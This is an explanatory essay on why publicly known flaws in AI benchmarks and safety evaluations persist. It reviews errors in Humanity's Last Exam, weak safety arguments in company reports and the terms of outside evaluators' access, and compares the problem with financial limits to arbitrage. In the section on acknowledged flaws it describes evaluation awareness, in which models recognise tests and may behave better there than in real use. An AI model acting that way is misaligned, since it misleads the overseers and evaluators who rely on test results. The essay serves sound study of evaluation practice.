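# Why known flaws in AI evaluation and safety practice persist

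## What counts as a known flaw, and who could correct it

Companies that build advanced AI test each new model before releasing it, publish an account of the tests, and argue from the results that the model is safe enough to release. Researchers inside and outside these companies have found that some tests measure something narrower than their names suggest, and that some safety arguments rest on evidence too weak to support them. Many of these weaknesses are publicly known, and many have not been corrected.

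A *known flaw* here is a weakness in an AI test or safety practice that someone has described publicly with evidence. A *correction* is a change in what developers, evaluators or researchers do that removes the flaw; publishing a criticism is only a step towards one. Economists have a theory of why experts in financial markets can see that a price is wrong and still leave it wrong. Whether that theory helps explain why flaws persist in AI depends first on how the testing works and who can change it.

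### How developers test a model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a fair picture of how a developer tests such a system. The card is more than 200 pages long, and version 5.2 has since replaced the model it covers.

Part of the testing uses benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can use it to compare models. Developers use benchmarks mostly to measure general ability in fields such as programming, mathematics and science.

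Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Two of Anthropic's biology tests require the model to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The testers did much of this work on an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacked the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because refusals make a model look less capable than it is.

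Red-teaming puts people in the attacker's place. Anthropic asked specialists in chemical and biological defence to work through attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant the model added nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered insights that few living experts could. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. A published risk level therefore rests partly on judgement, even when the developer has set the rating scale in advance. Other tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Automated audits search for deception or willingness to go along with misuse, and the company monitors how the copies of the model used by its own staff behave.

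A safety framework is a company document that connects these results to decisions by naming levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level requires. Under Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches one threshold when it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one when it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold but not the higher one. OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. In *Path to Astra*, also from September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which obliged the company to add stronger safeguards.

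Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Most remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law. An interim instalment of the same survey, *Second key update* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), described the frameworks' implementation as mixed.

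Anthropic publishes the outcome in a system card released with each new model and in a periodic risk report on all its models together. The August 2026 edition of the report, *Risk Report* (2026), has a section on the limits of its own argument. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, wrote the thresholds and decided what the results meant.

### What a score can support

Much criticism of AI testing concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The idea comes from psychology and educational testing. A tester can directly observe how often a model gets a sum right, but "reasoning" and "intelligence" are constructs, which a tester can only infer from performance on tasks that may or may not require them. A test has poor construct validity if, for instance, a good score depends more on language skill or exam technique than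 on the ability the test is named for.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well a high score on GPQA supports three claims about a model. GPQA is a well-regarded benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only about 65%. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, since the benchmark leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It is very little evidence that the model has a general ability to reason at graduate level. Salaudeen and colleagues call their scoring subjective, and another reader might rate the claims differently, but the order of the three is hard to dispute.

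The same 448 questions can support one claim well and another poorly. A developer can correct this kind of flaw by making a narrower claim, which takes an afternoon of redrafting and may mean giving up a good headline, or somebody can build a broader test, which takes far longer. The choice also matters outside the companies because, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, the European Union's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to sort models by risk.

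Safety tests have the same problem. One of Anthropic's biology tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past gene-synthesis companies' screening of orders. Anthropic doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. The automatic grader may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would fail. Anthropic had raised this concern in earlier system cards and plans to retire the test, but it reported the result again in September for completeness.

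### Who could correct a flaw

A developer's staff write its tests, see models that the public does not, and can change the company's procedures without asking anyone outside. But they need their employer's permission to publish what they find.

Outside evaluators test a model without working for its developer. The best known are small research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given groups like these early versions of its models to supplement its own testing. Until recently, they often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, and safety depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

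Developers have begun to respond. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company.

The terms of these arrangements determine what an evaluator can do about a flaw. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December, to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but it may tell the public if the restrictions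 affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it.

An evaluator on such terms can still criticise. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the automation of AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, it cited the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, though METR cannot rewrite that survey itself.

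Academics and independent researchers have more freedom but less access. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel arrange evaluators by their distance from the developer, from in-house staff to contracted testers to people with no contract. Those without a contract can publish what they like, but a company's terms of service may forbid the reverse engineering or automated data collection that a study needs, and there is no established place to send a finding. Many therefore report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that other companies' models share. Benchmarks are a partial exception, because academics write many of them and can fix their own without a developer's consent, though they cannot make anyone adopt the new version.

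Governments have their own testing institutes. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on their safety practices, that the American and British institutes had helped test its o3 model before release. Such an institute can bring a state's authority and expertise to a finding, but compelling a developer to act on it generally takes a law.

Journalists rarely test models, but they can make a flaw embarrassing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compared OpenAI's embedded programme with the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. One researcher told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that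 it expects to deepen the arrangements.

### Four stages of correction

These people contribute at different points in a process that can be divided into four stages. Somebody has to *notice* that a test or practice may not do what its users claim. Somebody has to *prove* it with evidence that others can check. The people whose agreement counts have to *accept* that the flaw is real and worth attention. Finally, whoever controls the test, the claim or the procedure has to *change* it. No published source seems to divide the process in quite this way. Longpre and Appel come closest, proposing that a researcher report a flaw, the developer reproduce it, and the firms concerned then repair it.

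A known flaw is one that someone has described in public. It has therefore passed the first stage, and a failure to notice it cannot explain why it persists. Its correction may have stalled at any of the other three stages.

A flaw can be hard to prove when outsiders can't see the evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can therefore check only part of the reasoning behind those conclusions. Even when all the evidence is public, experts may not agree that something is a flaw. For example, they may disagree about how much a small survey sample matters.

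Nearly everyone acknowledges some other flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Recognising a test in this way is called *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its own risk report and measures how often it occurs. But cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's DNA test is a milder case of an acknowledged flaw. The company has stated the problem and promised a change but has not yet made it.

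An explanation of why a flaw persists has to identify the stage at which correction fails, because each stage needs a different remedy. Wider access for evaluators would help when a flaw is hard to prove, but not when the developer already concedes it. Blaming "bad incentives" in general explains little without specifying whose incentives they are and whether they discourage the critic from gathering proof or the developer from acting on it.

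### The comparison with finance

*Arbitrage* means buying what is underpriced and selling what is overpriced, which moves prices towards true value. Suppose one second-hand bookshop sells a textbook for £20 and another across town buys the same edition for £35. A student who notices can buy copies from the first shop, sell them to the second, and make £15 on each. As she does so, the first shop runs short and raises its price, while the second builds up stock and offers less. The gap shrinks until it barely covers her bus fare. She helps correct the prices without intending to, because the profit is enough reason to trade.

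Some shares and bonds stay mispriced for months or years while well-informed people look on, although the same reasoning suggests that they should not. A trader who knows that a share is worth more than it costs can buy it, and the buying pushes the price up. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gave the classic explanation for why prices can stay wrong anyway. Such traders usually invest other people's money and can lose it if the price gets worse before it gets better. The student could see both prices on the same afternoon, but a trader in shares has to wait, which is expensive. Economists use the phrase *limits to arbitrage* for the costs and risks that stop informed traders from removing a wrong price.

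A known flaw is like a wrong price because informed people can see a gap between what others think a test shows and what it actually shows. This comparison is an inference, since no published work appears to apply Shleifer and Vishny's theory to AI safety practice. It is also imperfect, because the student's purchases move the price and earn her a profit for moving it, while publishing a criticism doesn't change a test, and the researcher may earn nothing if someone else later changes it.

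There are four competing explanations for why the remaining flaws persist. The first, borrowed from finance, is that critics see the flaws but lack the resources and risk tolerance to prove them and keep pressing until they are corrected. A simpler explanation is that nobody pays for corrections, so capable people work on something else. The third is that developers benefit from leaving flaws in place, since a flattering test helps sell a model and a strict one may delay its release. The fourth is that the flaws are hard to fix, or that competent people still disagree about whether they are flaws at all.

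## Which flaws were publicly known, and how long they lasted

Researchers were publishing criticisms of AI benchmarks before ChatGPT existed. In 2021, Liao and colleagues surveyed several branches of machine learning and found much the same criticisms in all of them, including mistakes in the test questions, overuse of the same tests and comparisons with weak baselines. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites that survey as a predecessor and covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that are mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks.

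Eriksson and colleagues began with a 2021 article by Raji and colleagues, read the works it cited and the works that cited it, and repeated the process with each relevant find. The resulting collection shows how long people have been pointing out flaws and how fast the criticism is growing, but not how common each flaw is. Almost 55% of the publications date from 2023 or later. Eriksson and colleagues sort the complaints into nine groups, including poor records of who wrote the test questions and how, weak construct validity, and the gaming of results.

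### How common the flaws are

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) quantified some of these complaints. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts then kept 445, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The experts answered the same 21 questions about each paper they kept.

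Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers can't easily tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

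At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on questions that happened to be available, which Bean and colleagues show can be harmful using the example of the AIME, a school mathematics competition. The AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. Language models have trouble with larger numbers, so testing a model only on AIME questions shows little about how well it handles the arithmetic in an ordinary spreadsheet.

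These percentages are approximate. When two experts independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, 16.0% is so low that it would remain low even if readers disagreed about many of the papers. A paper may also get the ranking right without a significance test.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They classed 170 (81%) as testing only for already identified risks, usually with a fixed list of prompts. Two had a method that could find unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 of the 210 came with a statement of the risks they left out.

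Most of these benchmarks (79%) also reduce safety to a pass rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and the authors of just 14 give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. A pass rate also takes no account of how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

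The paper applies its formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. Haiku refused 97.8% of the test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. But in a set of real conversations, self-harm made up 0.05% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. By the formula, Haiku would comply with a harmful self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and with a sexual one about once in 110. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs. The adjustment is crude because it counts every real query in a category as being as harmful as the test prompts, but it still shows that two similar refusal rates can mean very different amounts of exposure.

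If safety benchmarks all measured one underlying quality, they would rank models in roughly the same order. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this for AI agents, which are models that act through tools, for instance by sending email or running commands on a computer. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, they catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. The four rankings agreed no more than they would by chance. Kendall's W, which is 1 when every ranking is identical and 0 when every model has the same average rank, was 0.10 (p = 0.94).

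The result means that a developer can honestly report a good score on one of the four benchmarks for a model that would do badly on another. It does not prove that any of the four is a bad test, because they cover three kinds of risk, and a model may well resist one kind and not another.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

The reviews show that flaws are common at a single point in time. Measuring how long a flaw lasts requires tracking it from the day someone publicly reported the flaw, and the history of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is unusually well documented.

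HLE is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, released in early 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how it was built. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions and supplied the answers, competing for $500,000 in prizes. A question went to human reviewers only if leading models failed it, and about 13,000 of the more than 70,000 logged attempts met that condition. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields but were not expected to verify every solution in full.

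This kind of filter concentrates errors. Suppose contributors submit 100 questions, five of which have the wrong answer on file. The models solve 80 of the 95 sound questions, and the organisers discard those 80. All five faulty questions survive, because a model that answers them correctly doesn't match the answer on file. That leaves 20 questions, five of them faulty, so the error rate has risen from 5% to 25%.

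The makers expected some errors, so Scale AI ran a "bug bounty" that offered rewards for reports of major ones, with priority to whoever reported each one first. The programme closed on 21 March 2025. By 3 April the makers had removed all correctly flagged errors, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the page where the company ranks models on the test. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search engine, checked those by hand, and removed any that were easy to look up. Models scored about the same afterwards.

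That July, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, published its own audit of HLE. Its staff had noticed answers that looked wrong while trying an agent on the chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reported that FutureHouse checked 321 text-only questions with its agent and independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on how one read the question.

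One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only a handful of atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answered "radon" or "xenon" after sensible research would have been marked wrong. As a partial fix, FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, according to the technology site The Decoder.

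By September 2025 the makers had responded to the criticism with their own review of chemistry, biology and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They attributed most of the difference between this figure and FutureHouse's to method. When they counted a question as faulty if a single reviewer disagreed with the answer, their own rate rose to 25%. With several reviewers, one would sometimes recall a decades-old paper that settled the matter in favour of the question's author. For the whole public set they estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%, which they considered normal for a benchmark of this kind.

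The makers' point about single reviewers is good, and FutureHouse's 29% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of plainly wrong answers. But even by the makers' own figure, experts dispute nearly one answer in five in these subjects. By the autumn of 2025, the two sides agreed that the flaw existed but still disagreed about its size.

Their 2026 paper promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. In the meantime, an outside team (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produced a repaired version, *HLE-Verified*. They checked all 2,500 questions with experts and several AI models, approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and set aside 689 whose validity they could not settle. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the repaired version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

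Those gains warrant caution because Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which builds the Qwen models and so has an interest in how models score. They also used models' answers as supporting evidence when deciding what to revise, which could bias the new answer key towards the answers models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

Scale Labs dates the latest version of HLE-Rolling to 17 September 2026, fourteen months after FutureHouse's audit, and describes a year of cleaning with help from outside experts. The makers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so HLE-Rolling scores are not directly comparable with older scores.

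Scale Labs still ranks new models on the original HLE. Sonnet 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, scores 46.1%, and the leader scores 54.8%. The makers of HLE-Rolling present it as a benchmark for researchers to move to once models approach the "noise ceiling", the point beyond which errors in the answer key prevent further progress. At a disagreement rate of 15.4%, that ceiling would be around 85%, and no model on the page is close to it. This is a fair argument for not hurrying if the scores are used only to rank models. It is much weaker if they are quoted as a measure of how far AI still is from human experts, because errors in the answer key already lower every good model's score.

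### Test results without an argument

In June 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were criticized by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices. All three companies had reported the results of dangerous-capability tests and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, but he argued that they mostly did not explain how the conclusion followed from the results. This complaint is harder to settle than an error in a benchmark, where the owners can look up the right answer.

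Stein-Perlman's clearest example was OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which gave results from four biology tests. On one, the model did so well that OpenAI considered the test nearly saturated, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI said its models were on the verge of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Stein-Perlman could find no explanation of why these scores meant o3 had not yet reached that point, or of what score would have meant it had. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without saying how human experts would have done. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but seldom explained what they meant.

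Despite his objections on other points, he thought DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest that the model lacked dangerous skills, even though the company had not said what would count as a high score.

The other half of his complaint was about *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. A tester who withholds a useful tool, or lets the model give up early, will underestimate it. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. METR had scored an Anthropic model at 0.51 on a set of AI research tasks where Anthropic itself reported 0.21, though Anthropic said the two figures were not directly comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed a model one attempt at each such task, while a real user can try several times and keep the best result. DeepMind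 had once done the same, but when it later recalculated its score to allow for repeated attempts, the figure rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman asked the companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds. He thought this should be easy. He also wanted better elicitation and some real accountability, which he accepted would take more effort.

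Anthropic now does some of what he asked. In its September 2026 system card, it states which scores it treats as notable and what each red-team rating means. Readers can therefore see which results worried the company and dispute its interpretation of them, which was seldom possible in 2025.

The step from results to conclusion is still hard to follow in places. Anthropic based its view that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the higher weapons threshold partly on the judgement of specialists, who did not all agree. METR's complaint about the reasoning in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is much like Stein-Perlman's complaint about a shorter document.

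Some of his criticism may also have stopped applying without anyone answering it. In 2025 the companies were mostly arguing that their models lacked a dangerous ability. By September 2026 Anthropic had conceded that Mythos 5.1 had such an ability, and OpenAI had conceded the same about Astra. A company that concedes this has to show that its safeguards work, which takes different evidence from showing that the ability is absent.

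### Eight flaws and their dates

The table lists these cases alongside several others and includes flaws that their owners fixed. It gives the date when somebody first published evidence of each flaw, which may be well after experts first noticed the flaw.

| Flaw | First shown publicly | What critics asked for | Correction | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark authors claim more than their scores support | By 2021, Raji and colleagues among others | Clear definitions and evidence of construct validity | Partial: Bean and colleagues found some evidence in 53.4% of papers up to 2024 | Open |
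| Major errors in the first release of HLE | Early 2025, readers in the bug bounty | Removal | April 2025, all correctly flagged errors | Fixed |
| HLE questions that a web search could answer | April 2025, HLE's makers | Removal | April 2025, in the same update | Fixed |
| One attempt per task in tests of AI research ability | By June 2025, Stein-Perlman | Several attempts | Google DeepMind had already recalculated one score | Fixed for that score |
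| Reports do not explain why results show safety | June 2025, Stein-Perlman | Stated thresholds, and what would change the company's mind | Partial, at Anthropic, by September 2026 | Partly open |
| Wrong chemistry and biology answers in HLE | July 2025, FutureHouse | Answers that agree with published research | Updated version, HLE-Rolling, September 2026 | Original still in use |
| Safety benchmarks ignore the severity of harm | January 2026, Yu and colleagues | Ratings of severity as well as likelihood | Partial: 36 of 210 benchmarks already graded severity | Open |
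| A good score on Anthropic's DNA-design test may not mean the designs work | Before September 2026, Anthropic | Retirement of the test | Planned | Still reported in September 2026 |

The quickest repairs were deletions and recalculations. The HLE team owned the questions it removed in April 2025, had good replacements in reserve, and found that scores hardly changed. DeepMind could recalculate its own result without anyone's permission. The slower repairs require people to do harder things, such as abandoning a test that others already quote or writing down an argument that may turn out to be weak. Eight selected examples cannot establish a rule, but they do show that people in the field sometimes correct known flaws.

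The choice of examples probably makes the field look worse than it is, because critics tend to write about flaws that haven't been fixed. HLE's makers described in their paper how they removed the searchable questions, but other owners may fix a test without announcing it. The large reviews have the same bias. Bean and colleagues read each benchmark's original paper, so they would still record a weakness that its makers had since corrected on their website.

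A publicly known flaw may still be known to very few people. Stein-Perlman wrote that some experts were already aware of the problems in the companies' reports but that nobody else had written them up, so the flaw is older than its date in the table. Even after publication, people who rely on those reports may not have learned of it. Similarly, someone who quotes an HLE score in a newspaper or a policy paper may never have heard of FutureHouse's audit.

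It is hardest to say how long a flaw lasted when it has been only partly repaired. The wrong answers in HLE lasted fourteen months if the September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling counts as the correction. If the correction has to reach the test on which Scale Labs ranks new models, they have lasted seventeen months and are still there. Someone who thinks 15.4% is an ordinary rate of disagreement among experts might say there was never much to correct. Evaluation awareness is widely acknowledged, but it has no row because there is no agreed repair and so no repair date to enter.

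Most of these flaws also became public too recently to be called long-lived. Six of the eight entered the public record in 2025 or 2026, and a flaw that Yu and colleagues described in January has been public through their work for at most eleven months. The complaint about construct validity has lasted at least five years, but it concerns a whole field. Bean and colleagues found more new benchmarks in each successive year, many by people who had no part in the earlier ones. Even if one team had corrected its 2021 benchmark at once, reviewers would still be finding the same weakness in other teams' benchmarks.

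## How informed traders can leave a wrong price uncorrected

In textbooks, arbitrage needs no money and carries no risk, so one alert person should be able to correct any wrong price. Shleifer and Vishny argue that almost no real trade meets these conditions, and their first example is a trade that nearly does.

### A safe trade that can still go wrong

A futures contract is a promise to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed today. In the 1990s, exchanges in London and Frankfurt both offered futures on German government bonds. Shleifer and Vishny suppose that the two contracts are identical, but that London's costs 240,000 Deutschmarks (DM) and Frankfurt's costs DM245,000. An arbitrageur buys the cheaper contract in London and sells the more expensive one in Frankfurt. The two contracts must be worth the same on the delivery date, so the arbitrageur is certain to make the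 DM5,000 difference.

But the arbitrageur has to wait for the profit, and must first deposit DM3,000 with the exchange in London and DM3,500 with the one in Frankfurt. If the two prices soon meet at DM242,500, each exchange pays the arbitrageur DM2,500 and returns the deposit.

Suppose instead that the Frankfurt price first climbs to DM250,000 while London's stays the same. The arbitrageur has to pay the Frankfurt exchange DM5,000 straight away, on top of the deposits. The gap has doubled, so the trade has become more attractive. An arbitrageur with enough cash can pay, wait for the prices to meet and still make the original DM5,000, but one without it has to close the position at a loss.

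In practice the two contracts also had different trading hours, settlement dates and delivery terms, so even a patient trader ran some risk that the two sides of the trade wouldn't match at the end.

Shleifer and Vishny argue that small traders seldom know enough to spot a wrong price. If a very large number of them did, they could correct it despite the shortage of cash, because each would need only a tiny position. The few specialists who know enough trade mostly with money from wealthy individuals, banks and endowments that know little about the market.

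### The three-period model

Shleifer and Vishny's model has one asset and three periods. In period 3 everyone learns the asset's true value, V, and the price moves to V. The arbitrageurs know V from the start, but their backers do not. The remaining buyers are *noise traders*, who trade on mistaken beliefs. Here they are too pessimistic, and spend less on the asset than it is worth, by an amount S1 in period 1 and S2 in period 2. Only one unit of the asset exists, so its price equals the total that people spend on it:

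p1 = V − S1 + D1

p2 = V − S2 + F2

In period 1, the price is p1 and arbitrageurs invest D1 out of a starting fund of F1. In period 2, the price is p2 and they invest their whole fund, F2, because the price is certain to rise to V in period 3. By assumption, their money alone is never enough to raise the price to V.

The size of F2 depends on the backers. If the arbitrageurs invested everything in period 1, so that D1 = F1, then

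F2 = F1 × (a × p2/p1 + 1 − a)

The ratio p2/p1 is the fund's return, and *a* measures how strongly backers react to it. If *a* is 1, a fund that loses 10% on its trades shrinks by 10%. If *a* is 2, it shrinks by 20%, because backers also withdraw an amount equal to the loss. This is *performance-based funding*, in which backers give or withdraw money according to recent results because they cannot judge the strategy itself.

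Shleifer and Vishny work through an example with V = 1, F1 = 0.2, S1 = 0.3, S2 = 0.4 and *a* = 1.2. In period 1 the price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90. Then the noise traders become more pessimistic. The lower price shrinks the fund, and the smaller fund spends less on the asset, which lowers the price again. To find where this ends, put the numbers into both equations:

p2 = 0.6 + F2

F2 = 0.2 × (1.2 × p2/0.9 − 0.2)

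The solution is a price of 0.7636 and a fund of 0.1636. The table compares this with other outcomes from the same equations.

| What happens to the arbitrageurs' money | Fund in period 2 | Price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| They can raise as much as they want | As much as they need | 1.00 |
| Somebody replaces what they lost | 0.2000 | 0.8000 |
| Nobody replaces it, but backers withdraw nothing (*a* = 1) | 0.1714 | 0.7714 |
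| Backers also withdraw some money (*a* = 1.2) | 0.1636 | 0.7636 |
| There are no arbitrageurs | 0 | 0.6000 |

Even at 0.80 the price would be wrong, because the noise traders are more pessimistic and the fund was small to begin with. Most of the further fall comes from the trading loss itself, and withdrawals lower the price by less than 0.01. Withdrawals matter more when backers react more strongly to losses. If *a* were 2 and the arbitrageurs had still invested everything at the start, the fund would shrink to 0.12 and the price would drop to 0.72.

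Anyone who buys the asset at 0.7636 is certain to make 31%, compared with 11% at the earlier price of 0.90. Yet the arbitrageurs have sold about 4% of their holding to pay their backers. As the mispricing grows, they become less able to correct it. Each extra 0.01 of pessimism in period 2 lowers the price by about 0.014, but would lower it by only 0.01 if somebody replaced the lost funds.

Arbitrageurs can anticipate this danger. In the example, they invest everything in period 1 only if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 0.35. If the chance is 0.5, they invest 0.1743 and keep the rest in cash because they fear a later loss. The price then falls only to 0.7766 if pessimism deepens, but the period 1 price is 0.8743 instead of 0.90, which is further from the true value.

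### Why backers withdraw at the worst time

The backers in this model are rational. They see that the fund has lost 15% and have to guess why. The manager may be bad at the job, the loss may be random, or the noise traders may have become more mistaken, in which case the backers should put more money in. The strategy is hard to understand and managers keep it secret from imitators, so the backers have only past returns to judge by. The more managers differ in ability, the more sense it makes to treat a loss as a sign of a bad manager.

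A confident manager might offer to cover part of any further loss. But a manager who has just lost a lot of money may not be able to afford it, and a bad manager could make the same offer and hope to get lucky. A fund can also forbid withdrawals, and some hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors) did so for one to three years. Shleifer and Vishny thought such restrictions were uncommon because they can trap investors with a bad manager. The restrictions also don't stop a bank that has lent the fund money from demanding it back.

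New funds should suffer most. Their backers have little past performance to judge by, so one bad year counts heavily against the manager. An older fund with a long record can keep its backers' money through a bad period and buy when prices are furthest from true value.

The manager faces a *horizon mismatch*, having to show results before the price is due to correct. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of value stocks, which are cheap relative to measures such as company earnings or the book value of assets. A broad portfolio of them beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in only about 60% of single years, but did so much more reliably over five years. A manager whose backers review results every year would therefore disappoint them about two years in five, even with a strategy that works. In 1990 and 1991, many value investors bought bank shares as they fell, lost most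 of the money they managed when the prices kept falling, and had to sell. The shares later did very well, but many of the funds had closed by then.

Shleifer and Vishny expected arbitrageurs to prefer markets where they can calculate value with confidence and collect the profit quickly. This matched what they saw in the 1990s, when hedge funds concentrated their arbitrage in bonds and currencies and did much less of it in shares.

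In their model, arbitrageurs make money on average and usually push prices the right way, but they can fail to do so in extreme conditions. If a price recovered gradually, backers who react strongly to results could speed up the correction by responding to the first gains with more money. Some traders have funding that doesn't depend on last year's returns, and enough of them could eliminate the effect.

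Shleifer and Vishny thought that investors act on a mispricing only long after it becomes public, even though publicity should help correct it by letting more people trade against it. They expected this delay especially when the evidence is noisy and the payoff is distant. This part of their argument most resembles the case of a publicly known flaw in an AI test.

### Other reasons to hold back

*Noise-trader risk* is the risk that uninformed demand pushes a wrong price further from the correct one before it recovers. The idea comes from a 1990 paper by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, summarised in Franzoni's lecture notes *Limits of Arbitrage* (2026). In their model, two identical assets can have different prices because demand for one of them is erratic and arbitrageurs may have to sell before it settles down. De Long and colleagues assumed that arbitrageurs have short horizons,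 and the backers in Shleifer and Vishny's model provide a reason why they would.

#### The cost of betting against a share

A trader needs only money to buy an underpriced share, but to profit from an overpriced one, the trader has to *sell it short*, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and later buying another to return to the lender. The trader pays a fee for as long as the loan lasts and gains only if the price falls by more than the fee.

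Gromb and Vayanos (2010) describe a famous case in *Limits of Arbitrage*, a survey of the theory. On 2 March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its stake in Palm, which made handheld devices, to the public. It promised to give its own shareholders the rest by the end of the year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed that day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145, but it closed at $81.81. Together, the two prices implied that the rest of 3Com's business was worth minus $22 billion.

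Anyone could see from simple multiplication that the price was wrong, yet it stayed wrong for about two months. The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, but hardly any Palm shares were available to borrow, and as Franzoni notes, lenders charged about 30% a year. Nobody knew exactly when 3Com would hand over its remaining Palm shares, so traders couldn't tell how long they would have to pay that fee.

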